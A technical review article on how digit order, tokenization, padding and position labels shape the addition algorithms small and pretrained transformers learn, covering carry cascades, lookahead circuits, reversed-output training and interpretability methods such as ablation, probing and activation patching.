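# How number and digit encodings shape the arithmetic algorithms transformers learn

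## What a transformer must work out to add two numbers

A transformer is the kind of neural network that ChatGPT and Claude run on. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit, and produces text one token at a time. Researchers often study what transformers learn from examples by training them to add whole numbers, because every sum has exactly one right answer and the network's method can be compared with the one taught in school.

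A number's encoding is everything that determines how it enters and leaves the model: the order of its digits, the number of digits per token, the padding and separators around them, and the labels that mark each token's position. Changing the encoding can change what a transformer has to compute at each step, even though the sum stays the same.

### Columns, alignment and carries

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates number formats with the sum 653 + 49 = 702. In the units column, 3 + 9 makes 12, so the units digit of the answer is 2 and a 1, called the carry, goes to the tens column. There, 5 + 4 makes 9 and the carry raises it to 10, so the tens digit is 0 and another carry goes to the hundreds column. Since 49 has no hundreds digit, the hundreds digit of the answer is 6 plus the carry, which is 7.

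Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$, counting from 0 at the right, and let $c_i$ be the carry into that column. The answer digit is $s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10$, and the next carry $c_{i+1}$ is 1 if $a_i + b_i + c_i \geq 10$ and 0 otherwise. No carry enters the units column, so $c_0 = 0$.

Adding two numbers involves two separate tasks. One is alignment, which means finding which digits of the two numbers have the same place value. When people add 653 and 49 on paper, they align the digits by writing the 9 under the 3. The text "653+49=" has no such layout. The units digits are three tokens apart in "653+49=", four apart in "653+149=", and 51 apart when both numbers have 50 digits, so no fixed rule such as "look three tokens back" will find the matching digit in every sum.

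The other job is carrying. How a column handles carries depends only on the sum of its own two digits. A column that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry to the next column, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to exactly 9 does so only if it receives a carry. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, therefore split addition into three tasks per column: add the digits and drop any ten, check whether the column produces a carry by itself, and check whether it sums to 9.

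Columns whose digits total 9 cause most of the difficulty. In 653 + 49 = 702, the tens column totals 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units digits. Changing 49 to 46 makes the answer 699, which differs from 702 in all three digits. A carry cascade is a run of columns that each total 9, with a carry coming in from the right. Quirke and Barez give the example 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry from 5 + 5 travels through two such columns. Cascades are rare in random sums. Only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs total 9, so the chance that a given carry goes through $k$ further columns is $10^{-k}$.

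In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) treat carrying and matching digits as separate obstacles. They tried to write schoolbook addition in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can represent easily. The carry has to travel from the lowest digit to the highest, the reverse of the order in which people write digits. They judged finding the matching digits to be the worse problem because it requires arithmetic on positions (to find the middle of the text, for instance), which RASP-L forbids.

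### What happens inside the network

These transformers are decoder-only, so each position in the text can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It usually also turns a position label, a number marking where the token is, into a second vector. Together these form the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

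Each layer makes two additions. With $h$ for the residual stream as it enters the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to mix the value vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. Quirke and Barez stress that attention heads are the only components that can move information between positions. Attention must therefore align the digits, which requires some head to put its weight on both the 3 and the 9. An MLP can then turn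 "a 3 and a 9 are present" into "write 2, carry 1".

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs the highest-scoring token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer with three single-digit tokens takes three passes. In 653 + 49 = 702, the network must produce the 7 in the pass that ends at the equals sign, before it has written any other digit, so it must work out both carries in that pass.

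A transformer applies a fixed number of layers in each pass, however long the numbers are, so it cannot keep repeating a step within a pass until a carry has moved through all the digits it affects. But it can repeat steps across passes. Zhou and colleagues point out that each written token becomes input for the next pass, so a model can use its earlier output as working memory. Whether that helps with carrying depends on which digits it has already written.

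An encoding fixes the following choices:

- Digit order: 702 in plain order has its highest digit first, and 207 is the same number in reversed order; with reversed output only the answer is turned round, as in 653 + 49 = 207.
- Digits per token: 653 may arrive as three single-digit tokens or as one multi-digit token.
- Padding and separators: zeros can bring the numbers to equal length, as in 653 + 049 = 0702, and extra marks can stand between digits or name their places.
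- Position labels: the label may count tokens from the start of the text or follow the digit's place in its number.

### Scoring, and the test on longer numbers

Most studies of addition report exact match, the share of problems on which every digit of the answer is right. An answer of 712 to the sum above scores zero, although two of its three digits are correct. Exact match is harder to achieve on longer numbers. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would reach about 37% exact match on 100-digit answers. Real errors are less evenly spread. When the models in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) failed on 20-digit sums, they usually got only a few digits wrong, mostly the leading one or two.

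Quirke and Barez trained their model on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, and it answered new ones with low error, so it had not just memorized answers. But a model could do this without a general procedure for addition. It might have learned a separate routine for each of the five columns, each tied to fixed positions in the text. It would then pass every five-digit test but have no routine for a sixth column.

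Researchers are therefore interested in length generalization, which means correct answers on numbers longer than any the model saw in training. The same weights define a function on texts of any length, so a procedure that works for columns in general should also work on longer sums. Zhou and colleagues think success indicates that the model has learned the correct algorithm. Cho and colleagues argue that a lack of length generalization is evidence that a model has not understood the structure of the task.

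Neither inference is safe. Evidence against trusting success predates the work on transformers. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) studied an earlier kind of network that added random numbers far longer than its training examples and got more than 99% of the sums right. But most of their decimal models became unreliable once a carry had to travel more than about six columns. Random tests were unlikely to reveal this because they almost never include such a sum. When the researchers trained 1,121 copies from different random starting weights, the error rate passed 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits in 94% of them, while about 5.5% stayed below that rate until carries reached at least 33 digits.

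Transformers show the same gap. Zhou and colleagues tested models on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000, and some models that could handle longer random sums failed. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) later used a test set built to include at least 500 examples for each maximum cascade length. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) used a hard-carry set of sums like 999 + 999, with the largest possible carry in every column. Without a test of this kind, a high score on long random sums is weak evidence that a model can handle cascades.

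In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. Some used both attention layers and also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while others did not use the second attention layer and failed on longer lists. The models that failed could not sort runs of consecutive integers even in short lists. Such tight spacing is rare in short random lists but common in long ones, so the longer test partly exposed a weakness the models already had. Longer sums have a similar effect because they leave more room for carry cascades.

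A model may also fail on longer numbers even if it has learned a correct procedure for adding columns. If it has a separate learned vector for each position label, training on short sums never adjusts the vectors for distant positions, so the model may fail at length 60 because the vector for label 60 still has its random starting values. Cho and colleagues address this by starting the labels from a random number during training, so that all of them get used. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that success also depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so a comparison of two encodings with one trained model each may mostly reflect this randomness.

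### Tools for looking inside

Since scores cannot show which procedure a model uses, researchers also examine its internal vectors. The easiest place to start is an attention map, a grid showing how much weight a head gives to each earlier token from each position. If a head puts most of its weight on the 3 and the 9 just when the model needs the units digit, it is probably helping with alignment. The map does not show what the head does with those digits, as Quirke and Barez found with their own maps. A large weight also does not prove that the head matters for the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

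Ablation tests a component's importance directly by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) and checking whether the answers get worse. Gatmiry and colleagues used it to distinguish their two kinds of sorting model. Removing the second attention layer left one kind with full accuracy on whole lists and reduced the other's to around zero. A drop shows that the model relied on the component but not what for, because one vector can hold many facts. The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence, because other components can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then make up much of the loss (about 70% in one study it cites).

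A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the model's internal vectors, such as whether a carry enters the tens column. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. If the residual stream holds a 3 and a 9, a powerful enough probe can compute the carry from them even if the model never did. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, with probes trained on random representations as a baseline. They also caution that low accuracy doesn't prove the information is absent.

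Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another input to see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, the source could be 613 + 29 = 642, which has a carry into the tens column, and the target 653 + 46 = 699, which does not. The researcher saves one vector while running the model on the source, inserts it at the same place while running the model on the target, and reads the tens digit of the output. If the digit stays at 9, the patch had no visible effect on it. If it changes to 0, the patch added a carry without changing the target's own digits, since 5 + 4 + 1 ends in 0. If it changes to 4, the vector contained either the source's final tens digit or everything needed to compute it.

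A precise prediction like this makes patching more informative than ablation if the inputs are well chosen. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) used patching to study multiplication. When each source example was matched to a target example, patching changed the digit to the one implied by the source's carry in 85–95% of cases. When the patch was an unmatched group average, which confounded the carry with the column's own total, the digit changed this way in about 10% of cases.

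The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish pasting a vector from a working run into a corrupted one, which tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, from pasting a corrupted vector into a working run, which tests whether the original vector is necessary. These tests can give different results. For example, the 7 in 702 requires both a carry from the units and tens digits that sum to 9, and the corrupted sum 613 + 22 = 635 has neither. Restoring only one of these signals in the corrupted run doesn't produce a carry into the hundreds, so each looks irrelevant. But corrupting either one in the working run removes the 7.

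Patching results hold only for the kinds of input the researcher tried, so an experiment on sums without cascades does not test how the model handles cascades. Even when the tests succeed, explanations of a mechanism tend to be partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of components researchers identify as producing some behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

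## Highest digit first: circuits that work out the carry in advance

When a model adds 653 and 49 and writes the highest digit first, it has to work out the carry from the units column within one forward pass, before it can write the 7 of 702. Researchers call this lookahead. Writing the lowest digit first would avoid most of it.

The later digits are easier. The units digit needs no carry, and the digits already written determine some of the other carries. Suppose the hundreds digits total 6 and the model has written a 7. A carry must have come out of the tens column. If the tens digits are 5 and 4, they total 9, so a carry must also have come into that column, and the tens digit of the answer is 0. In a carry cascade, the hard step is therefore the digit just to the left of the run of 9s. In principle, the model can work out the digits in the run from its own output.

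### One layer: a short lookahead

Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on five-digit sums, with one digit per token. The error on each answer digit fell separately during training, which suggested that the model computes the digits in separate streams. To find out when it does the calculation, they ablated the residual stream at one token position at a time. Ablating positions before the equals sign had no effect, while ablating the equals sign or a later position mainly affected the answer digit the model was about to write.

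A one-layer network cannot benefit from starting the calculation while it is still reading the second number, although Quirke and Barez thought the model could have started then. Its attention heads read only the original token vectors, so what the network computes at one position can reach a later one only through the digits it writes.

For a middle digit, such as the thousands, the three heads read three neighbouring columns. One head reads the thousands digits so that the model can add them and keep the last digit of the sum. Ablating this head raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from 0.05 to 3.7 on sums without carries. Another head reads the hundreds digits and registers whether they produce a carry, total 9, or do neither. The remaining head reads the tens digits and registers only whether they produce a carry. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke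 and Barez propose, but did not test, that the MLP has memorized the right answer digit for each.

On this account, the model works out a carry from only the next two columns to the right. That is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column that totals 9, but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. In the second sum, the carry starts in the units column, which no head reads when the model writes the thousands digit.

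The lookahead may be even shorter. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that the one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. A model that looked only one column ahead would write 0901, while the two-column procedure would produce 0001. When they trained another one-layer model of this kind, it got 12,621 of a million sums wrong.

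### What a second layer adds

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) compared networks of different depths on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. The one-layer models never did, and their internal vectors did not separate the digits that needed an incoming carry from those that did not.

Most of these models were encoder-only, so every position can attend to every other and the model outputs all the answer digits at once. Digit order does not constrain such models, but they still have to compute every carry in a single pass, as a plain-order model does for its leading digit.

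In the first layer of the two-layer network, attention brought together the two digits of each column, and the MLP grouped the columns by whether their total was below 9, exactly 9, or at least 10. In the second layer, attention fetched the result from the column to the right, which showed whether a carry was coming in, and the final MLP added the 1 if it was. A one-layer network cannot fetch the carry this way, because a head can read "this column produces a carry" from another position only after an earlier layer has computed it there.

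Kruthoff checked this division by removing parts of the network. Without the final MLP, the models still got 90–96% of the digits right in sums without carries. Digits that needed a carry were right at most 14% of the time, and the wrong ones were exactly 1 too low. Without one second-layer head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, digits that needed a carry still received one, but so did many that didn't need one.

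A small decoder-only model split the computation in the same way. Removing about 92 neurons from its final MLP left every digit correct in sums without carries, but accuracy on digits that needed a carry fell to 27% or less.

However, these results do not show how a network would handle a longer cascade of carries, because in three-digit sums with totals below 1,000, a carry can pass through only one column whose digits add up to 9. After training on three-digit sums, the models got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data made accuracy nearly perfect, and the network still divided the work in the same way. One model trained without these extra sums did fairly well on six-digit sums partway through training, then lost the ability as it specialized in three-digit sums.

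### An exact procedure that runs from left to right

Quirke and colleagues looked for a procedure that handles cascades of any length. They trained small models until these made almost no errors, examined them, and wrote down an algorithm that would explain what they found. It begins by giving each column one of three values:

$$\mathrm{ST}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \le 8 \\ 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } a_i + b_i = 9 \end{cases}$$

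Here 1 means a carry, 0 means no carry, and $U$ means uncertain. A units column that totals 9 gets 0, because no carry can enter it.

A second function, TriAdd, combines the value $X$ of a higher column with the value $Y$ of a lower one:

$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Applying it repeatedly gives the resolved carry out of each column, which Quirke and colleagues call SV. For the hundreds column,

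$$\mathrm{SV}_2 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(\mathrm{TriAdd}(\mathrm{ST}_2, \mathrm{ST}_1), \mathrm{ST}_0).$$

In words, start at the column in question, go right to the first column that is not uncertain, and copy its value. The units column is never uncertain, so the search always ends. Each answer digit is then $s_i = (a_i + b_i + \mathrm{SV}_{i-1}) \bmod 10$, with no carry into the units column, and the extra leading digit is simply the carry out of the highest column. For 653 + 049 the steps are:

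| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 + 0 | 5 + 4 | 3 + 9 |
| Column value (ST) | 0 | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry out (SV) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0 | 3 + 9 = 12, write 2 |

With the leading 0, the answer is 0702.

This procedure can start at the left because it can record that a carry is still unknown, whereas schoolbook addition needs a definite carry at every step and so has to start at the right. As the digits of 049 arrive, the 0 shows that the hundreds column produces no carry, so the leading digit is 0. The 4 leaves the tens column uncertain, so the next digit could still be 6 or 7. The 9 then produces a carry in the units column, which makes that digit 7. In 555 + 448 = 1003, two adjacent columns are uncertain until the last digit resolves both. Quirke and colleagues ran the algorithm as a Python program on a million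 sums, and it made no errors.

### Training models that handle cascades

The study covers 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers and three or four attention heads per layer. Of these, 16 learned addition, 7 learned subtraction and 23 learned both. Each model was trained on numbers of one fixed length, between 5 and 15 digits, so the results do not measure length generalization. Every digit was a separate token. The answers began with a plus or minus sign, which gave the models one more forward pass before writing the leading digit.

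Early models failed on long cascades, so the researchers changed 60% of the training data to make rare cases more common. For addition, they took random sums and altered some digits of one number so that those columns totalled 9. Subtraction has a similar difficulty, because whether a column needs to borrow is uncertain when its two digits are equal.

Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors on a million test questions. The two-layer addition models for 5 to 13 digits made at most three errors each, while the 14-digit model made 199 and the 15-digit model made 10. If the test questions were random, a million 13-digit sums would include only about three in which a carry passes through six or more columns. However, Quirke and colleagues report that their models solve individual sums with long carry cascades, such as 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003.

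The evidence that depth matters is fairly direct. Before adding a second layer, the researchers tried training the one-layer model on more cascades, which made it learn faster but did not reduce its final loss. Adding a fourth or fifth attention head, or extra tokens between the question and the answer, did not reduce the loss either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. The evidence that the enriched data matters is weaker, because the researchers describe the data as a fix for the failures of early models and do not compare two-layer models trained with and without it.

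### Testing whether the models use the procedure

Quirke and colleagues then checked whether the accurate models use this algorithm. A program searched each model for components (attention heads or MLPs at particular token positions) that behaved as the algorithm requires, and ablated each candidate to see whether the predicted errors appeared. All 27 accurate models that could add had a component for every step, in an order that would let the algorithm work. The head that performed a given step varied from model to model.

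A search like this can find only the steps its designers thought of, so they also tested whether the components it found were enough. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 instead. In a harsher test, they replaced the outputs with values from other sums, and accuracy fell to 62% of the original. The components they had mapped therefore account for most of the model's accuracy, but probably not all of it.

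The strongest evidence comes from activation patching in four models that add six-digit or eight-digit numbers, two of which also subtract. Swapping internal vectors between sums that differed in the carry that decides a cascade changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry. Swaps between sums with the same deciding carry had no such effect. The researchers also blended the two versions of the carry signal in varying proportions before it reached the MLP that adds it to the digits. The output switched abruptly from one digit to the other, so the MLP treats the carry as either present or absent.

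The same experiments showed that the models depart from the written algorithm in some details. They compute a carry signal for each column as soon as they have read its digits, but the signal has two values instead of three. The algorithm resolves every cascade by the time it reaches the equals sign, but probes could read the resolved carry only later, as the models were writing the answer. The delay was two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three in eight-digit ones.

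Some of the mechanism is still unknown. Several heads deliver the same carry, so removing any one of them has little effect, and the researchers did not establish that any single head picks out the column that determines the outcome of a cascade. In models for ten or more digits, they could not clearly locate with probes where the running carry comes from.

### How far pretrained models look ahead

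Pretrained language models learn plain-order addition from the sums in their training text. Kruthoff looked for the two-layer mechanism in three 7-billion-parameter models and found partial signs of it. Llemma answered 87% of four-digit sums correctly and Zephyr 85%. Removing two attention heads that matched up the digits of the two numbers cut their accuracy to 30% and 34%. Carrying mistakes made up 64% of Llemma's errors and 74% of Zephyr's. Alpaca solved only a third of the sums to begin with.

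Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models look just one column ahead. Suppose the digits in the next column total $t$ and the largest carry that could enter that column is $c_{\max}$. The carry out of it must then lie between

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

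where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the proposed rule picks one at random. With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1 and the values differ only when $t = 9$.

They tested this on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which write one digit per token, using sets of three-digit sums with different carry patterns. The models usually got the leading digit right when the tens digits did not total 9. They struggled with sums like 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398, where the tens digits total 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units digits. A wrong first digit also affected the digits after it. For 246 + 155, a model that began with 3 tended to continue to 391, the result without a carry into the tens column.

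Probes gave weaker support. While Mistral and Gemma 2 were producing the leading digit, probes could identify the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the units column at that stage. But the units column affects the leading digit only through its carry, and a model could represent that carry without representing the digit. A probe with access only to the carry could identify the units digit about 19% of the time, so a score below 24% does not show that the carry is missing.

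The overall accuracies fit the rule less well than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% accuracy on the leading digit by treating the 19 possible column totals as equally likely. But 10% of random digit pairs total 9, so guessing in those cases should give about 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral scored 94.0% and the smaller Gemma 2 model 92.2%, which is consistent with a one-column lookahead. The larger Gemma 2 model scored 98.8%, so it must get most of the uncertain cases right and probably uses more than the next column at least some of the time. This counts against the paper's claim that the limit holds regardless of model size.

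Adding more numbers makes a short lookahead less useful because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits total 28 and the incoming carry could be from 0 to 3, so the outgoing carry could be 2 or 3. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave the outgoing carry uncertain, and the predicted accuracy on the leading digit falls to 88%. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues on sums of up to 11 numbers, the models' accuracy on the leading digit declined roughly as the rule predicts, and fell somewhat further with eight or more numbers.

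Llama-3-8B, which puts up to three digits in a token, showed a similar weakness. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write the token 223 before the token 016. The carry into the thousands starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column, where the digits add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy on the thousands digit in sums like this, but not when the hundreds column produced the carry by itself.

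Two layers were enough for Quirke and colleagues' networks, and these models have many more, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain their errors on short sums. Their training data is a more plausible cause, because a one-column lookahead already gets the leading digit right in about 95% of random two-number sums, and a better method could improve accuracy only slightly. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether training on harder sums would extend the lookahead.

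*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025) offers some evidence that it could help. The paper attributes Mistral-7B's failures on long sums to attention heads that do not attend to the whole sequence. Intervening on the model's internal computation raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. Fine-tuning created a new mechanism for complex cases, but the model still had trouble with numbers longer than those it had trained on. People can write down an exact algorithm for addition in plain order, but the clearest examples so far are networks with at least two layers, trained on many cascades and tested at the lengths they were trained on.

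## Lowest digit first: what reversing the answer changes

If a model writes the answer to 653 + 49 as 207, with the lowest digit first, it no longer has to look ahead. The first digit depends only on the 3 and the 9, and every later digit depends on its own column and the carry into it. The carry never appears in the text, but the model can recover it from the digit it has just written.

### A rule for one column at a time

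A column that sends out a carry keeps 10 less than its total, so its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its own two digits. If a column sends out no carry, its answer digit is at least as large as that sum. The carry into column $i$ is therefore

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{i-1} < a_{i-1} + b_{i-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For 653 + 49, the model first adds 3 and 9 to get 12 and writes 2. Since 2 is less than 12, there is a carry into the tens column, where 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the model writes 0. Since 0 is less than 5 + 4 = 9, there is also a carry into the hundreds column, and the model writes 6 + 1 = 7 as the last digit.

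Carry cascades need no special treatment when the model writes the lowest digit first. In 445 + 555, whose reversed answer is 0001, the carry moves up one column with each digit the model writes, so each forward pass needs only the current column and the one before it. The same would be true of a cascade through 50 columns.

Reversing only the answer does not help the model align digits, because it has to read the operands from right to left while it writes from left to right. The distance back to the digits it needs therefore grows by two tokens with each answer digit. Reversing the operands as well keeps this distance constant within a sum.

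### What small models gain

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) argues that a model must learn a global function of all the digits to write the answer in plain order, but only a local function to write it in reverse.

They tested this with NanoGPT, a small GPT with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, trained from random weights on sums of two numbers of up to three digits. They balanced the training data so that a set of 10,000 examples included all 100 sums of one-digit numbers, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with roughly equal numbers of examples for zero, one, two and three carries.

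With plain output, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed output, the model failed at first but learned to add almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. As the maximum length of the sums rose from 5 digits to 7 and then 10, the model needed about the same number of examples with reversed output but more and more with plain output.

Digit order may not explain the whole gap. Each reversed example had a dollar sign at both ends, and the plain examples had none. Lee and colleagues had already found that zero-padding improved both formats and that a single symbol could replace the padding, so the plain examples lacked an aid that the reversed ones had.

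Reversing the answer did not produce length generalization. Lee and colleagues trained a reversed-output model on only one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Untrained position labels could explain the four-digit failure but not the two-digit failure, because a two-digit sum fits within the positions that three-digit sums use. The one-column rule works at any length, so the model must have learned something narrower.

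### Operations that do not start at the lowest digit

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 models, whose training text already included plain arithmetic, on 1,000 examples per task. In the Davinci version, reversing the answer raised accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8% to 66%. They suggest that the model had to unlearn the plain format, but that explanation applies equally to addition, where accuracy rose.

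Negative answers may be part of the reason. In 128 − 367 = −239, the last digit is 9, although 8 − 7 is 1. To write the 9 first, the model has to use the leading digits to determine which number is larger, so reversing the answer does not make this kind of subtraction local.

Multiplying long numbers can remain hard even when the answer is reversed. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model from random weights on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. Reversing the product raised accuracy from 67% to 100% for two three-digit numbers, but only from 8% to 28% for two four-digit numbers and from 1% to 2% for two five-digit numbers. Adding zero-padding brought all three to 100%. Starting at the lowest digit means the model no longer has to anticipate carries from digits it hasn't written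 yet, but a middle digit of the product of two five-digit numbers still combines up to five pairs of digits and a carry that can be larger than 1.

Long division works from the highest digit down. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both answer orders on division and multiplication. In a model with several layers, reversing the answer raised accuracy on multiplying two long numbers from 79.1% to 99.9%, but lowered accuracy on division from 65.1% to 30.1%. With a single layer, accuracy on both tasks was close to zero in either order. So reversal helps when the calculation produces low digits first, and even then the model may need more layers.

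### Which digits the models learn first

*Shattered Compositionality* reports that a model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when it was trained to write the units digit first. The researchers used almost the same model as Lee and colleagues, with 10.63 million parameters, but trained it on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. An example is 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, or 0471 with reversed output. The order of learning was the same with plain and reversed output, but the plain-output model converged faster overall.

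The reversed-output model therefore went through a stage in which it wrote wrong low digits followed by correct high ones. Its answers at that stage, read as whole numbers, clustered around the correct sum. The spread narrowed as training continued, much as if the model were rounding more finely.

The paper explains this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity $X$ tells about another quantity $Y$:

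$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between an operand digit and an answer digit is zero when the two are independent. A 9 in the hundreds place of one operand makes a high thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the mutual information between these two digits is positive. If one number ends in 9, every units digit of the answer is still equally likely, because the other three numbers are random. The researchers prove that, under uniform sampling, the thousands digit is the only answer digit that any single operand digit helps to predict.

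The lower digits become predictable once the carry out of their column is known. Suppose the units column sends out no carry and one of its digits is 8. The answer digit must then be 8 or 9. The hypothesis is that the model first learns the strongest simple correlation, which gives it a partial representation of the carries and so makes the next digit down learnable. During training, the model's predictions came to depend on the operand digits as strongly as the correct answers do, one answer digit at a time, and the loss and the error on that digit dropped as this happened. The paper acknowledges that these measurements do not show how the model represents carries internally.

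In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model writes this digit last, so it cannot affect the input for the other three, and schoolbook addition does not use it to compute them. Yet error on the units, tens and hundreds stayed near 90%, no better than guessing, after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The lower digits also did not improve in 800,000 steps when the researchers left the answers correct but stopped training the model on the thousands digit, so noisy labels were not the cause.

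The reversed-output model learned the units digit when the tens digit was random but never when the hundreds digit was random, so the dependence between digits is not a strict chain. In plain order, a random hundreds digit only delayed learning. The model needed about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000 for the tens, and about 200,000 instead of 40,000 for the units.

Models still learned from the highest digit down after most changes of set-up, including reversed operands, scrambled output orders, other random starting weights, larger models and sums of only two numbers. When position was encoded with rotary embeddings or T5-style relative biases instead, the reversed-output model again learned the higher digits from the top down, but it had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar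 in shallow transformers adding two numbers with reversed output. The models could already predict the final carry, the highest digit of the answer, while the overall loss was still on a plateau.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Lee and colleagues found that reversed output was easier to learn than plain output, while *Shattered Compositionality* found the opposite. The models were nearly identical, so the conflicting results probably come from differences in the task, the data or the measure of success.

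When a model adds two numbers, the rule for a column covers 200 cases, because there are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. With four numbers, there are 10,000 combinations of digits and the carry ranges from 0 to 3, which makes 40,000 cases. A model that writes its answer in reverse has to begin with the units column, where no single digit helps predict the answer.

The balanced data of Lee and colleagues also made the units column easier to learn. It contained every sum of two one-digit numbers, so the model could train on that column alone. When sums add four numbers drawn uniformly up to 999, only one in 100 million has four one-digit numbers, so a training set of a million examples would probably contain none.

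Lee and colleagues asked how many different examples a model needs, while the later comparison of convergence measured training steps on a large fixed set. A format can need fewer examples and still take more training steps to learn. Needing few examples is also compatible with learning the highest digit first, because Lee and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on whole answers, which doesn't show which digit a model learned first.

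Results differ on which digit models learn first in plain addition. Qiu and colleagues trained one-layer models on sums of two five-digit numbers, and the loss on the units digit fell much faster than on any other digit. In the two-number runs in *Shattered Compositionality*, six-layer models trained on three-digit numbers learned the highest digit first. The studies also differed in learning rate and amount of training, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

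### What the trained models compute

The order in which a model learns to predict the digits of an answer does not determine the procedure it ends up using. For example, a model could first learn the thousands digit by estimating the size of the sum, and later switch to working column by column.

Lee and colleagues tested how much their three-digit models relied on digits they had already written by replacing the first two answer digits with random wrong ones and checking the third. The reversed-output model's third digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. The model evidently computed the column's sum from the operands and used its earlier output only to find the carry, as the one-column rule requires. But a model can work out the carry from the operands alone unless the previous column totals 9, which happens in about 10% of random sums. The 19% error rate therefore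 suggests that this model relied on its earlier output more often than necessary.

The third digit the plain-output model writes is the units digit, which depends only on the operands' units digits. When the digits before it were wrong, the model got it right only half the time, and 38% of its answers were off by more than 1. So the model was using earlier output that the units digit doesn't depend on.

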